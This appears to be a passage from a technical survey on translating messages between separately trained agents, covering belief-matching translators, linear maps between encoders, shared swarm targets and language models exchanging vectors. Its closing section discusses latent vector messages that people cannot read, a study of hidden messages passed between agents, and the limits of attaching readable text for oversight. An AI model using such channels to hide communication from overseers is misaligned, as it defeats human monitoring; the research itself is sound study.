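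They also prove a limit on the loss for idealised one-step games, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a receiver that always takes the best action for its beliefs. If the translation has a divergence of at most $D$, the expected reward falls by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. The proof shows that the two beliefs differ on average by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability of any event. Swapping one belief for the other changes an action's expected reward by at most this amount, and the proof swaps them twice, which gives $\sqrt{2D}$. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the loss to 0.2. For the hexagon, the limit is above 1, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

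A more conventional approach would choose the phrase that people use most often in situations where the agent sends $z$. That can favour common phrases that convey little information. The belief criterion can choose a rarer phrase if it conveys the same information as $z$. For example, if the agents report map coordinates and only a few people do, the criterion can match the agents' messages to those people's words.

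#### How well the translations worked

In the hardest test, two cars that could not see each other had to cross a map without colliding. Andreas and colleagues recorded nearly 400 games between people, who exchanged more than 2,000 messages. They measured how often a receiver could tell which of two situations a message came from. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Learned agents were right 85% of the time with their own messages. With people's messages, they were right 61% of the time using the translator and 45% using the conventional approach. In the other direction, a model fitted to people's messages stood in for human receivers, and it was right 57% of the time using the translator and 45% using the conventional approach. This model was right 77% of the time with untranslated human messages, and it agreed with real people's choices 77% of the time.

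The translator therefore preserved some information but lost most of it, and it made little difference to the driving. When an agent shared the road with a replay of a recorded human driver, 67% of games succeeded with either method and 64% with random translations. Belief matching worked better in simpler games about colours and birds. In the colour game, the model of a human receiver did slightly better with translated agent messages than with people's own words.

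This method requires a model of how likely each sender is to use each message in each situation, but the two senders don't have to describe the same scene at the same moment. The models of people were built from only a few hundred games, which limited their accuracy.

### A linear map fitted on pairs

If both encoders can process observations of the same states, we can compare their codes directly. In the example with swapped axes, the translator is a matrix $W$ with four unknown entries, and one pair of codes gives only two equations. The swap turns (0.9, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.9), but so does a matrix that multiplies the first number by 2/9 and the second by 9/2. That matrix would turn (0.3, 0.5) into about (0.07, 2.25), whereas agent 2 would send (0.5, 0.3). Adding this second pair determines all four entries, and the only solution is the swap.

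In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to separately trained predictive encoders. Their experiments had three steps:

1. They trained two encoders on different views of the same environment. The encoders shared no weights, and neither received any signal from the other.
2. They collected pairs of pictures of the same state, one from each view, and computed a 384-number code for each picture.
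3. They chose the $W$ that minimised $\sum_n \|z_n^{(2)} - W z_n^{(1)}\|^2$, where $z_n^{(1)}$ and $z_n^{(2)}$ are the two codes in pair $n$. They then tested it on pairs they had held back.

The matrix has 147,456 entries, so it takes at least 384 pairs to determine them without further assumptions. The main score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the second encoder's codes that the map explains. It is 1 for a perfect translation and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

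The smallNORB dataset contains photographs of toys. One encoder learned from pictures taken at 0 degrees and the other from pictures taken at 160 degrees, almost the opposite side. The other dataset, nuScenes, comes from cameras that face different ways on the same car. The last column of the table shows the share of a picture's ten nearest neighbours that stay the same after alignment.

| Encoders and pictures | $R^2$ | Neighbours shared |
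|---|---|---|
| Predictive, smallNORB | 0.891 | 73% |
| Predictive, nuScenes front and rear | 0.852 | 66% |
| Masked autoencoder, smallNORB | 0.882 | 69% |
| Pixel autoencoder, smallNORB | 0.611 | 42% |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive), smallNORB | 0.987 | 88% |
| Predictive, smallNORB with patches shuffled | 0.720 | 31% |
| Predictive, smallNORB with pixels shuffled | 0.616 | 14% |

#### How to read the scores

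Shuffling the pixels destroys the toy's shape, yet the score is still 0.616, slightly higher than the pixel autoencoder's score on intact pictures. Both pictures in a pair have the same lighting, and shuffling does not change overall brightness, so the map can explain much of the variance without any information about the object. A score of 0.891 is therefore best compared with a baseline of about 0.6 rather than zero. The neighbours are better evidence that the codes represent objects similarly, since shuffling reduced the share that matched from 73% to 14%.

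The table also gives little reason to credit prediction specifically. MoCo v3 clearly beat the predictive encoder on both measures, and the masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of a picture, nearly matched it. Zhang and colleagues found a predictive advantage on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but those results are hard to trust. The $R^2$ for their ImageNet encoders is 0.873 in one table and 0.489 in another. Two rival methods also have identical scores on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

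Front and rear cameras show few of the same objects, so the nuScenes score probably depends on facts about the whole scene, such as the weather, the time of day or the type of street. Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the pairs by timestamp, which could put almost identical frames from one drive in both the fitting and test sets.

A more practical test is to move a probe from one encoder to the other. If a probe computes $a^\top z^{(1)}$, the matching probe for the second encoder has weights $W^{-\top}a$. For example, if the second encoder swaps the two axes, a probe that reads distance from the first number, $a = (1, 0)$, becomes $(0, 1)$, which reads it from the second. In the experiment, a translated probe was 51.7% accurate, compared with 49.6% for the original probe applied directly to the other encoder's codes. This gain of 2.1 percentage points is small, given that the codes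 supposedly differ by little more than a linear map.

The pairs must also be matched correctly. When Zhang and colleagues mismatched 10% of them, $R^2$ on smallNORB fell from 0.891 to 0.814, and with 30% it fell to 0.692. The map's condition number, which compares how much it stretches codes in different directions, rose from 1.7 to 138. At 138, translating in reverse can greatly magnify small errors. Moving robots would easily produce such mismatches if they paired pictures taken at slightly different times.

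#### Why the relationship should be linear at all

Zhang and colleagues support their finding with a proof about predictive encoders. If encoder $f$ and predictor $p$ make no errors, then for any invertible matrix $A$, the encoder $Af$ and the predictor $A\,p(A^{-1}z)$ also make none. The new predictor undoes the multiplication by $A$, applies $p$, and multiplies the result by $A$ again.

The argument also works for a nonlinear change. For any invertible function $h$, the encoder $h(f(x))$ and the predictor $h(p(h^{-1}(z)))$ make no errors either. The proof therefore shows that codes can differ by a matrix, but not that they must. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't guarantee a linear relationship. Similar architectures and training methods may explain why one appeared here.

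### Why a fixed map cannot replace a pose

In *Social-JEPA*, no agent acted on a translated message. Suppose a pedestrian is visible only to the front camera. A map fitted to predict the rear camera's code from the front camera's can drop the pedestrian without predicting any worse. Communication would often require the map to keep such information, because a sender's most useful reports are often about things the receiver can't see.

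For communication, fitting $W$ by running both encoders on the same pictures would make more sense. Two robots could exchange a set of recorded pictures once and then use the resulting map for every later message. The translated message would still describe the scene from the sender's viewpoint, so the receiver would need to know the sender's pose relative to its own to locate anything in the scene.

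The experiments could include a change of viewpoint in $W$ only because that change was constant. The toy pictures were always 160 degrees apart, and the cameras were fixed to one car. Suppose instead that two robots can turn, that they are almost at the same spot, and that each robot's code is the hazard's position in its own frame. The correct map multiplies both coordinates by −1 when the robots face opposite ways and leaves them unchanged when they face the same way. If each case occurs half the time, regardless of where the hazard is, the single map with the lowest squared error is the average of the two, which is zero. Its $R^2$ is also zero, even though a perfect linear map exists at every moment.

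The two kinds of correction can be separated. Suppose the sender's code is $z_s = A p_s$ and the receiver's is $z_r = B p_r$, where $p_s$ and $p_r$ are the hazard's position in each robot's frame. The change-of-frame formula then gives

$$z_r = B\,R(\theta_s - \theta_r)\,A^{-1} z_s + B\,R(\theta_r)^\top (t_s - t_r).$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ stay fixed once the encoders are trained, but the rotation and the shift change whenever either robot moves. A system could learn the fixed part from pairs and obtain the rest from measured or estimated poses. Real image codes are harder because they don't represent position so simply, so rotating the view may change them nonlinearly.

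### One target for every robot

Training agents towards a common target can prevent some of the mismatch. Gazzaev and colleagues had every robot in a simulated swarm predict the same 1,105-number description of the swarm's near future. A frozen encoder and a fixed averaging rule compute this description from the true future states of all the robots. At each step, a robot makes its prediction from its own recent observations and 64-number messages from its neighbours.

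Unlike an autoencoder's code, the predicted description is the network's final output and has a fixed target, so a robot that swapped two of the numbers would be wrong.

Gazzaev and colleagues compared this with a similar network that learned to reconstruct the robots' future positions and velocities. Probes then estimated ten properties of the swarm, such as how connected it was. With the learned target, errors were 28% lower under familiar conditions and 64 to 76% lower with new communication networks or larger swarms. The robots' estimates were also closer to one another in all 12 training runs, although the loss did not directly reward agreement.

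Some agreement follows from accuracy, because two estimates that are each within a distance $e$ of the truth can be at most $2e$ apart. But accuracy isn't the whole explanation, because networks trained directly on the ten properties were less accurate than the swarm with the learned target, yet agreed more closely with each other.

The common target doesn't standardise the messages. The robots send their internal memories, and no loss compares these with a fixed target. Each receiver averages the memories it receives, which works because all the robots run the same weights. Separately trained robots could use incompatible memories, which Gazzaev and colleagues did not test. When they removed absolute positions in one experiment, the learned target still reduced error by 18% and disagreement by 52%. But the robots shared an orientation and a scale, so the problem of independent local frames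 remains open.

### Language models that exchange vectors

Language-model agents can also use trained adapters, small networks that turn one model's internal vectors into input for another. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) passed vectors from a Qwen model's plan to a Llama model carrying out household tasks in a text game. The Llama model succeeded in 71.4% of tasks in unfamiliar settings, about the same as with vectors from another Llama model. A Llama agent trained without a plan or message succeeded in 70.3%. The adapter therefore connected the two model families but added little in this test. The difference was larger in familiar settings, where the Llama model succeeded in 71.0% of tasks with the Qwen vectors and the agent trained without a plan or message succeeded in 67.2%.

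Accuracy can also improve for reasons other than a message's content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that a relay between copies of a Qwen model raised accuracy on 60 mathematics problems by 15 points. Messages from other problems still raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points depended on having the right message.

People can't read these vectors directly, but they can test what some of them convey. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) changed one entry in a code table that only the sender could see. The receiver answered with the new code every time, which shows that the message conveyed it without being translated into words. Their adapters were trained for particular tasks and brought no detectable benefit on others. For routine oversight, *Beyond tokens* suggests sending a short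 readable text with the vectors and linking the two cryptographically. The link could reveal whether someone had altered the vectors in transit, but not whether the text describes them accurately.
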